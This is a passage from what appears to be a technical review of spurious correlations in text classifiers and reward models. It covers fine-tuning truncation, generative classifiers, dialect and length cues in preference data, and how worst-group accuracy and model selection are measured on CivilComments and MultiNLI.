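The first piece has a singular value of 3 and the second has a singular value of 1. For the input (1, 1), the first piece adds (3, 3) to the output and the second adds nothing. For the input (1, −1), the second piece adds (1, −1) and the first adds nothing. Dropping the second piece therefore keeps the change in output for the first input and removes it for the second. If the task depended on the first direction and the cue on the second, truncation would keep the part of the change that serves the task and remove the part that responds to the cue.

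Sun and Troitskii measured the difference in accuracy between majority examples, where the cue points to the right label, and minority examples, where it misleads. They tried keeping between 90% and 5% of the pieces and reported the largest reduction in this gap among settings that lowered accuracy by less than two points. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reduction ranged from 23% (the 1-billion-parameter model on MultiNLI) to 68% (the smallest model on CivilComments). The best settings kept 5% to 20% of the pieces.

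The abstract claims a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments with the same loss of accuracy, but a 68% cut in the gap is only about a threefold reduction. A fivefold reduction would require an 80% cut. The method is not fully label-free, because choosing how many pieces to keep requires group labels. Reporting the best of several settings on the data used to choose it also tends to overstate the gain.

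Sun and Troitskii ran three controls on CivilComments to test whether the order of the pieces matters. When they kept the smallest pieces instead of the largest, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping a random selection gave results in between. They also trained with LoRA, which restricts the change to a small number of directions from the start. At ranks from 16 to 256, LoRA never matched full fine-tuning's accuracy with a smaller gap, so a low-rank change is not enough by itself.

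### Removing the cue or undoing the fine-tuning

Truncation also moves the network a long way back towards its state before fine-tuning. The spectrum is fairly flat. In the layers Sun and Troitskii examined, it took 73% to 78% of the pieces to account for 90% of the change, measured by squared singular values. Keeping only the top 20% must therefore discard at least about 30% of the change by that measure.

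In an artificial test, Sun and Troitskii placed a marker before every negative film review in the training data and before none of the positive ones. In the evaluation data, half of the reviews of each kind carried the marker. The fine-tuned model scored 51%, with a gap of 83 points, which implies about 93% accuracy where the marker agreed with the label and 10% where it did not. When truncation kept 5% of the pieces, accuracy rose to 87% and the gap fell to about four points. The original model had scored 88% with almost no gap, so truncation had undone the fine-tuning. They had predicted this, reasoning that the marker was the only thing the model had to learn.

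On the four ordinary datasets, accuracy stayed near the fine-tuned level while the gap moved towards that of the original model. Sun and Troitskii take this as a sign that the task and the cue occupy different pieces of the update. But shrinking the whole update evenly could produce the same pattern. Suppose the original model gives hostile wording a weight of 1 and an identity mention a weight of 0, and fine-tuning adds 2 and 4. The weights become 3 and 4, so the mention outweighs the wording when the two conflict. With a quarter of the update, the weights are 1.5 and 1, and the wording outweighs the mention. The gap closes with no loss of accuracy, even though the cue was not specifically targeted. Multiplying the update by a constant would test this explanation, but the controls did not include it. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that each reduction may reflect selective removal, partial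 reversion or both.

Reversion only helps if the original model does not use the cue, and instruction-tuned models sometimes use it. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning it, to judge from hospital discharge summaries whether patients had each of 16 diseases. Changing the one word that gave the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although the clinical evidence stayed the same.

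Their correction also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It compares the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" at an early layer and at the last one. If both layers favour the same answer and the preference grows enough between them, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If the preference barely grows and the early answer was "Yes", it pushes the output towards "No". It does not change other predictions. This corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct predictions wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct predictions wrong. For hypertension, the disease most affected by the gender word, the share of answers that changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. The method can be used without knowing the cue, but much of the reliance on gender remains.

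### Post-training methods and model size

Developers usually adapt language models in several ways after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared these three methods on Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with spurious correlation set at 10% or 90%. The table gives accuracy on one instruction-following task at 90%.

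| Method | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |
| KTO | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| DPO | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

The largest model did best only with DPO. Under DPO, raising the correlation from 10% to 90% lowered its score by 4.2 points, compared with 3.2 for the middle model and 1.6 for the smallest. These differences are small and come from one task. On another instruction-following task, every model scored zero with supervised fine-tuning at both correlation levels, so the cue's effect can't be measured there. Still, the results give no reason to expect that size alone protects a model.

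### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the text, *p*(*y* | *x*). A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given the label and applies Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained a small language model to write comments after a special token for "toxic" or "non-toxic". To classify a comment, they run the model once with each token and compare the probabilities it gives to the comment's words:

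$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

The argument for this approach is that an ordinary classifier learns little more from most examples once it can use a cue to predict their labels confidently, because its loss on them is then close to zero. A generative classifier still has to predict every word, including insults, so it keeps learning even after it has learned that toxic comments often mention a religion. Li and colleagues checked this on CivilComments by measuring the size of the gradient for each example. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient soon vanished for majority examples and later shrank for minority ones, while in the generative classifier it stayed about equal for both and rose slightly.

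With unlimited data and the correct class proportions, Bayes' rule gives both kinds of classifier the same probabilities, so a perfect generative classifier would use an identity mention exactly as much as the training data warrant. Any advantage of generative classifiers therefore has to come from how the networks learn from limited data.

Li and colleagues explored that question with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier. When the features are independent given the label, it weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. In their example, a core feature has an average of +1 or −1 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. If the cue also takes the values +1 and −1, the weights are

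$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{0.15^2} \approx 89, \qquad w_{\text{cue}} = \frac{1.6}{0.36} \approx 4.4$$

The cue barely matters, but if the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6, that feature's weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier is right on only about 63% of the examples where the cue misleads. In their simulations at this noise level, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and minority examples. The approach therefore suits tasks where the real signal is very consistent, and hostile wording may not be consistent enough.

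The table gives their results on CivilComments. They trained every network from scratch and tuned it without group labels. The last three rows use the same network with different objectives.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9% | 49.4% |
| JTT | 89.2% | 55.6% |
| Class balancing | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Predict the label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
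| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the text from the label (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The improvement came from predicting the text from the label. Learning to predict text did not help by itself, since the second-to-last row is no better than the one above it. But the generative classifier's average accuracy was about 11 points below ERM's, and below the roughly 89% a classifier would get by calling every comment non-toxic. It must have wrongly flagged many harmless comments.

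Class balance may explain part of the gain. Bayes' rule multiplies *p*(*x* | *y*) by the frequency of the label, *p*(*y*). Li and colleagues' general algorithm includes this factor, but their description of the text classifier leaves it out. Because toxic comments are rare in the data, this omission raises the predicted odds of toxicity nearly eightfold, much as balancing the classes would. Lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold until both classifiers flag the same number of comments would give a fairer comparison.

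The generative model had 42 million parameters, fewer than DistilBERT, and was not pretrained. A larger version did better than a smaller one on both measures, but this does not show whether the method would improve on fine-tuning a modern pretrained model.

### Cues in preference data

A reward model gives a score *r*(*x*, *A*) to an answer *A* to a prompt *x*. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, and then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores. A cue that the reward model learns can therefore shape everything the chatbot writes. The usual training objective treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that people prefer the first answer:

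$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, A) - r(x, B))}}$$

If *A* scores 2 and *B* scores 1, the predicted probability that *A* is preferred is 73%. If *B* is longer and the reward model has learned to add 1.5 points for length, that probability falls to 38%, and training the chatbot on these scores would favour the worse answer.

The first two stages of *UNMASK* generate candidate cues as code and test their association with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied these stages to RewardBench2, a benchmark of prompts with chosen and rejected answers. The table gives some of the patterns they found in its subsets.

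| Subset | Pattern | Outcome it predicts | Odds ratio | Answers with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
| Safety | Request for personal information, refusal phrase in the answer | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
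| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |

The last column is hard to interpret without a comparison. The odds ratio for length implies that people or the benchmark's rules rejected about 42% of the shorter answers in the Focus subset, compared with 82% of the long ones. Answers with section headings were chosen less than half the time, but still more often than answers without them, which were chosen about 24% of the time. In another subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

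These results describe a benchmark, since Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on it. They say the results recover known biases of reward models, but the usual concern is that reward models favour long answers, and here long answers tend to lose. A reward model with that bias would score badly on the Focus subset, while one that favoured short answers whatever their content would score well. The refusals raise the same question as negation did. Declining to reveal someone's personal information is often the right answer, so a reward model should favour it, but it should not favour the word "sorry" in any answer. Only an experiment that changed the apology and kept the refusal could distinguish the two.

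### Dialect in reward models

People's comparisons of answers can also reflect their attitudes to dialect, as toxicity labels do. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from the original RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE), and counted how often each model scored the chosen answer higher. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

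In one example, the prompt asks for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but the order reversed when the prompt and answers were in African American English (AAE).

Lower accuracy alone does not show that a model is biased against AAE, because any unfamiliar wording might lower accuracy. Mire and colleagues therefore also compared the scores of matching texts in AAE and mainstream English. All 17 models scored mainstream English higher than the rule-based AAE translations. The results were mixed on 2,365 pairs that matched people's own AAE, written or transcribed, with mainstream versions by human translators. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The translation rules may explain why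 the two sets of results differ. AAE speakers had rated translations made with the spelling rules as only moderately natural, at 3.0 out of 5, so the reward models may have penalized odd text as well as dialect. The human pairs are also an imperfect test because they had no prompts, and reward models normally score responses to prompts.

A later study found smaller and less consistent effects. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems written in both AAE and Standard American English, with the same correct answers for both versions. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but which version scored higher depended on the task. Pooled over the models, scores were higher for the standard version on algorithm problems and for the AAE version on logic and planning, with no clear difference for mathematics.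 All the effects were small. In one model family, the preference for the standard version reversed after instruction tuning.

Yang varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. If a question in AAE lowers the scores of all its answers equally, the difference *r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*) stays the same, and the reward model still prefers the same answer. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test detects changes in which answer the model prefers, and these changes matter more for training a chatbot.

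Yang also scored single word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that the models do not simply penalize dialect words. However, the two lists also differ in meaning, so the comparison cannot isolate a preference for dialect.

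Mire and colleagues also report that, given a prompt in AAE, the reward models tended to favour answers in mainstream English. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what AAE speakers want from a chatbot, and Mire and colleagues call for research with those communities to find out.

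## How robustness is scored and how models are chosen

Published worst-group accuracies on CivilComments are not always comparable, because papers differ in how they divide the comments into groups and in how they choose which classifier to report.

### Sixteen groups or four

CivilComments-WILDS has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. For each identity *a*, Koh and colleagues measure the true positive rate (TPR), the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of non-toxic comments that it leaves alone. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the 16 rates:

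$$\text{WGA}_{16} = \min_{a} \; \min(\text{TPR}_a, \text{TNR}_a)$$

Other researchers merge the eight identities into one attribute. This gives four groups: toxic and non-toxic comments that mention at least one identity, and toxic and non-toxic comments that mention none.

The invented example below has three identities, and no comment mentions more than one. All the figures come from the same set of predictions.

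| Comments that mention | Toxic, classified correctly | Non-toxic, classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 55 of 100 (55%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) |
| Women | 300 of 400 (75%) | 1,880 of 2,000 (94%) |
| Black people | 255 of 300 (85%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Any of the three | 610 of 800 (76%) | 3,190 of 3,500 (91%) |
| None of them | 476 of 700 (68%) | 7,680 of 8,000 (96%) |

When identities are scored separately, the worst group is toxic comments about Christians, with 55% accuracy. Merging the identities raises worst-group accuracy to 68%, and the worst group becomes toxic comments that mention no identity, which the 16-group score leaves out. Merging also hides the error expected from an identity cue, because the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the harmless comments about Black people but only 9% of the harmless comments about any identity.

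The two scores have no fixed conversion. Merging usually raises the score because it averages over identities, but groups of comments that mention no identity can lower it, as can comments that mention several. Suppose one comment mentions women, one mentions Muslims and one mentions both, and the classifier gets only the last one right. Its accuracy is 50% for each identity and 33% for the merged group.

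### Which published scores can be compared

The table lists worst-group accuracies on CivilComments. The scores in set A use the 16 groups and those in set B use four. All the classifiers are BERT models except the one from Koh and colleagues, which is a DistilBERT model.

| Source | Method | Groups scored | Use of annotators' group labels | ERM, same paper | Method's score | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
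| Koh and colleagues | Class balancing | 16 | None in training | 56.0% | 69.2% | A |
| Liu and colleagues | JTT | 16 | Tuning | 57.4% | 69.3% | A |
| Liu and colleagues | Group DRO | 16 | Training and tuning | 57.4% | 69.9% | A |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | DFR | 16 | Refitting the last layer | 55.6% | 70.1% | A |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | DFR | 16 | None in training; code assigned the groups | 59.0% | 71.8% | A |
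| Wang and colleagues | ProME | 16 | Refitting and selection | not listed | 78.7% | A |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Class balancing | 4 | None | not listed | 77.6% | B |
| Izmailov and colleagues | DFR | 4 | Refitting the last layer | 61.0% | 78.8% | B |

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reached 72.0% by sampling groups equally. They trained on the four merged groups but do not state which groups they scored, so it is unclear which set their result belongs to.

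Yang and colleagues reached 68.6% without group labels, but on a different version of the data. They describe their split as the standard one, yet it has 148,304 training comments and 71,854 test comments, while CivilComments-WILDS has 269,038 and 133,782. The sizes may differ because they listed each comment once for every identity it mentions and left out comments that mention none.

Even within set A, the first five scores are within three points of one another, so they are hard to rank. The choice of network makes a larger difference. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, ERM without group labels scored 65.6% with BERT, 61.0% with RoBERTa, 51.8% with DistilBERT and 14.7% with GPT-2. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, a paper from January 2026, also uses the 16 groups and the official test comments, but its classifier takes hashed counts of short word sequences as input, so its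 scores are of little use for judging BERT. A method's gain over ERM in the same experiment is a safer guide than its score, if the researchers tuned ERM with equal care.

### Sampling error

The smallest of the 16 test groups has 520 comments. If a classifier gets 57% of them right, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 53% to 61%. Researchers often report the variation between training runs instead. That variation doesn't include this error, because every run uses the same test comments.

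Taking the minimum also biases the score downwards. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 70% in each of 16 separate groups of 500 comments. Because of chance variation, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 66.4%, compared with 67.9% if there were only four such groups. The real groups overlap and differ in accuracy, so the size of the bias will differ too, but dividing the data into more groups tends to lower the score even if the classifier is equally accurate on all of them.

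As a precaution, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) requires at least 100 examples per group. Its CivilComments classifier was least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%. Koh and colleagues' ERM classifier did poorly on toxic comments that mention other religions. In these groups, the first classifier's errors were false alarms and the second's were missed abuse, so reports of worst-group accuracy should name the group.

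### Precision

Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The two hypothetical classifiers below label the same 1,000 comments, of which 110 are toxic. The groups are the toxic and non-toxic classes.

| Classifier | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
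| First | 66 of 110 | 27 of 890 | 60% | 71% | 92.9% |
| Second | 88 of 110 | 134 of 890 | 80% | 40% | 84.4% |

The second classifier has the better worst-group accuracy, but most of the comments it flags are harmless. A moderation team that automatically removes flagged comments would probably prefer the first.

Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across their benchmark. In the data sets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. A classifier that separates the classes better can improve on both measures. But when toxic comments are the weak group, lowering the threshold for flagging a comment will often raise worst-group accuracy and usually lower precision.

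### Subgroup AUC

Accuracy and precision depend on the classification threshold, but users of a toxicity classifier may choose different thresholds or use the scores only to sort comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed threshold-independent measures based on the AUC, which is how often a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. These measures compare comments that mention an identity (the subgroup) with the remaining comments (the background).

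| Measure | Harmless comments from | Toxic comments from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the identity |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Subgroup | Background | False positives: harmless comments about the identity score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Subgroup | False negatives: toxic comments about the identity score too low |

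Suppose two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.3, and two toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.8. In the subgroup, the harmless comments score 0.4 and 0.7, and the toxic ones 0.9 and 0.95. Subgroup AUC is 1 because both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones. BNSP AUC is also 1. But the harmless subgroup comment at 0.7 scores higher than the toxic background comment at 0.6, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order and BPSN AUC is 0.75. The classifier can tell toxic from harmless comments about the identity, but it scores all of them too high for a threshold that suits the background.

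A smaller shift may leave every pair in the right order. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues compare comments with the same label. For toxic comments, the average equality gap is

$$\text{AEG}^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(\text{background toxic comment scores higher than subgroup toxic comment})$$

and there is a matching gap for harmless comments. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5, with zero meaning no consistent shift. In one of their simulations, all three AUCs were at least 0.99 while both gaps were 0.42. Whether such a shift matters depends on how people use the scores. None of the five measures reacts if the subgroup's scores are just more spread out around the same averages, without any overlap between toxic and harmless comments.

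Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of the toxicity classifier in Perspective, a public moderation service. On template sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It distinguished toxic from harmless sentences containing the word, but more often than not it gave a harmless one a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another identity. A later version, trained with added harmless examples as Dixon and colleagues had proposed, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. On real comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less.

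With several values for every identity, researchers still need a way to summarize them. A public competition on the data used a power mean, which *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes. For *N* identities with AUCs *m*₁ to *m*_N, it is

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

A power mean with a negative *p* gives more weight to low values. If eight identities have an AUC of 0.9 and one has 0.6, the ordinary mean is 0.87, the minimum is 0.60, and the power mean with *p* = −5 is 0.81. The power mean is less sensitive than the minimum to sampling error in one small group, but it can hide a serious failure on that group.

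### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic. AUC cannot detect poor calibration, because replacing every score by its square would leave the order unchanged. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which divides the *n* predictions into bins by score. If bin *b* has *n*_b predictions,

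$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \, \text{observed frequency in } b - \text{average score in } b \, \right|$$

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compares the ranking and calibration of DistilBERT when trained with ERM, reweighting by group size, and Group DRO. The study used 160,000 CivilComments examples for training and 20,000 for testing. The table shows results for all comments and for the 276 test comments that mention white people, the identity with the largest gap in error rate under ERM.

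| | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| ECE, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| BPSN AUC, white | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| ECE for white minus background ECE | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Error rate for white minus background rate | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |

Both group methods raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities and lowered BNSP AUC for those with enough toxic comments to measure it. Harmless comments about an identity thus became less likely to outscore toxic background comments, but toxic comments about it became easier to miss. Subgroup AUC hardly changed. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap in error rate for comments about white people did not shrink.

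The small calibration gap under Group DRO is not an improvement, because the scores had become unreliable for all groups. Its ECE on background comments was 0.118, compared with 0.010 for ERM.

Surana concludes that ERM is significantly miscalibrated on every identity, with gaps from 0.029 to 0.134. Part of these gaps is probably an artefact of group size. In a small sample, the observed frequency in each bin differs from the average score by chance, and ECE adds up these differences regardless of sign. Only 83 comments mention Jewish people. If they were spread evenly over the lowest eight of Surana's 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.10. For the 18,217 background comments, the figure would be below 0.01. Real scores cluster near zero, which reduces the effect, but the comparison still favours the background. Surana's confidence intervals do not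 correct this bias, because resampling a small group adds more chance variation of the same kind. The gap of 0.232 under reweighting is too large to explain this way.

Calibration matters when a system passes uncertain cases to a human moderator. Surana tested this by discarding the predictions closest to 0.5. With ERM, keeping the most confident 70% lowered the error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. On comments about white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more for all three methods, however many predictions he discarded, because many of the wrong predictions were made with high confidence. With Group DRO, the overall error rate rose as he discarded more.

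Both group methods also made a few extreme errors. Of the examined harmless comments about white, Muslim, or gay and lesbian people, ERM scored none above 0.99 for toxicity. Reweighting scored 2.5% to 4.3% of them that high, depending on the group, and Group DRO scored 1.5% to 3.3%. These percentages represent few comments. For example, the 3.8% for white people under reweighting is about seven comments.

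Surana tried to fix the calibration with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, but the best constant for all three methods was 1, which changes nothing. Group DRO had shifted scores towards toxicity in general, and temperature scaling cannot undo such a shift because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Adding a constant to the logits could undo it, but Surana did not report trying this.

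The Group DRO results may not apply to other implementations. Background comments still held 83% of the group weight after Surana lowered the step size for the weights, so training did not concentrate on the identities as intended.

### Choosing a model with group labels

Training produces many candidate classifiers, one for each combination of settings and stopping point. Researchers usually keep the candidate with the best average accuracy on validation data. In the precision example, they would keep the first classifier under that rule, but the second if they selected by worst-group accuracy.

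Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the selection rule affects worst-group accuracy. They trained seven methods on CivilComments, MultiNLI and two image data sets, with 50 random combinations of settings per method and five runs of each. They selected models once by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data and once by average accuracy. The last column shows how much worst-group accuracy fell when they selected by average accuracy, averaged over the four data sets.

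| Method | Group labels in training | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Loss if selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 61.3% | 67.6% | 15.6 points |
| JTT | No | 67.8% | 67.5% | 19.7 points |
| Classes sampled equally | No | 67.5% | 68.0% | 13.1 points |
| Larger classes cut to size | No | 51.2% | 64.9% | 24.4 points |
| Groups sampled equally | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% | 17.2 points |
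| Larger groups cut to size | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% | 14.9 points |

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Averaged over the four data sets, the best method with group labels in training scored 80.5% and the best without them scored 76.2%, a difference of 4.3 points. Selecting models by average accuracy lowered every method's score by at least 10 points.

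The conclusion does not hold for MultiNLI, where Group DRO beat the best method that trained without group labels by 10 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for this data set because so few pairs contain a negation word. Their comparison also leaves open whether model selection needs group labels or just a better rule than average accuracy.

The table also weakens the evidence for JTT. Liu and colleagues reported that JTT outperformed ERM on MultiNLI, but Idrissi and colleagues did not find this gain in their experiment, where the standard deviations were one to two points. On CivilComments, JTT gained 6.5 points, about as much as sampling the classes equally did.

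### Choosing a model without group labels

A simple alternative is to select by worst-class accuracy, which requires only the ordinary labels. Yang and colleagues tested this rule alongside others in a benchmark of over 10,000 trained models. For each training run, they used each rule to choose a stopping point from the validation results, then compared the worst-group test accuracy at that point with the highest at any stopping point in the run. Their appendix gives the gaps for all 12 data sets.

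| Selection rule | Loss, CivilComments | Loss, MultiNLI | Average loss, 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 3.2 points | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 3.5 points | 3.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Highest AUC | 8.2 points | 4.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Highest average accuracy | 13.7 points | 3.7 points | 10.2 points |
| Lowest ECE | 14.4 points | 24.6 points | 17.9 points |

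Worst-class accuracy was the best selection rule in all three columns. Average accuracy was a poor rule on CivilComments because toxic comments are a minority (about 17.5% in Yang and colleagues' version of the data), so a classifier can do poorly on them without losing much average accuracy. The three MultiNLI classes are equal in size, so average and class-balanced accuracy are nearly the same there and led to the same loss.

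The last row shows heavy losses from selecting the model with the lowest ECE, which suggests that the best-calibrated models were often poor on the worst group. Yang and colleagues present the relationship as another trade-off, but they write that ECE falls as worst-group accuracy rises. Since a lower ECE is better, that pattern would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together.

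Worst-class accuracy works on CivilComments because toxic comments are the weaker class, so a model that improves on them tends to improve on most of the weak groups. It should be less sensitive to the weak group in MultiNLI, where neutral pairs with a listed negation word make up only 2.9% of the neutral training pairs. If the proportion is similar in the validation data, a fall of 20 points in that group lowers accuracy on the neutral class by only about 0.6 points. The rule can also fail on single runs, since its average loss of 3.2 points on CivilComments had a standard deviation of 5.2.

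For their main results, Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy for all model selection and gave the methods no group labels. Methods designed to use group labels, such as Group DRO and DFR, used class labels instead. The table shows some of the scores on the two text benchmarks.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| JTT | 51.0% | 65.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 42.2% | 57.3% |
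| CVaR training | 62.9% | 48.2% |
| Group DRO on classes | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| DFR on classes | 64.4% | 63.8% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced classes | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| Square-root class reweighting | 68.6% | 63.8% |

The last method had the highest CivilComments score. On MultiNLI, the best method scored 66.8%, only 0.4 points above ordinary training (ERM), whose score had a standard deviation of 2.3. So without group labels, none of the tested methods clearly improved on ordinary training for the negation cue, and the methods that emphasize high-loss examples often did worse.

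JTT's result is unstable, however. In a separate comparison of network designs, again with BERT and without group labels, Yang and colleagues report 69.6% for JTT on CivilComments, almost 19 points more than in the main table. In the same comparison, group labels raised DFR's score from 62.4% to 69.7%.

### What "without group labels" means

JTT and EIIL need no group labels in training, but their best-known scores depend on tuning with group-labelled validation data. Someone without these labels cannot repeat that tuning and should not expect the same scores. Idrissi and colleagues found that JTT lost 19.7 points under a bad selection rule. Yang and colleagues' two JTT scores show how much results can vary even when the rule is good.

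Even Yang and colleagues' setting may not be entirely free of group labels. If they left out comments that mention no identity, they had to use the identity labels to decide which comments to keep.

One argument for tuning with group labels is that reporting worst-group accuracy requires them for the test data anyway, and labelling a validation set as well costs far less than labelling the training set. But a researcher who has those validation labels can also train on them, so JTT should be compared with methods that do. Two such methods are DFR, which scores within a point of JTT on CivilComments, and PG-DRO, which beats JTT by 4.3 points on CivilComments and 6.3 points on MultiNLI.

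A labelled validation set also needs enough examples in its smallest group. In the CivilComments validation set, that group has about 176 comments if the groups have the same proportions as in the test data, so accuracy on that group has a standard error of almost four percentage points. If a researcher compared 50 equally good settings on a group of that size and their errors were independent, the best validation score would exceed that setting's true accuracy by about eight points on average. The real excess is smaller because all settings are evaluated on the same comments, which makes their errors correlated, but small differences between settings are still largely noise.

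Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested the harder case where validation data are scarce and contain the same strong cue as the training data. They compared five correction methods, including Group DRO and DFR, on image classification. With so few minority examples, model selection and tuning became unreliable. They argue that earlier evaluations overestimated how well such methods work in practice because their validation sets contained plenty of minority examples. They also replaced the true group labels with labels inferred by clustering heatmaps of the image regions the network relied on, which worked poorly when the minority groups were very small. None of their data are text, and the validation sets of CivilComments and MultiNLI are far larger than theirs. A moderation team with a few hundred labelled comments from a new forum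 would be closer to their situation.
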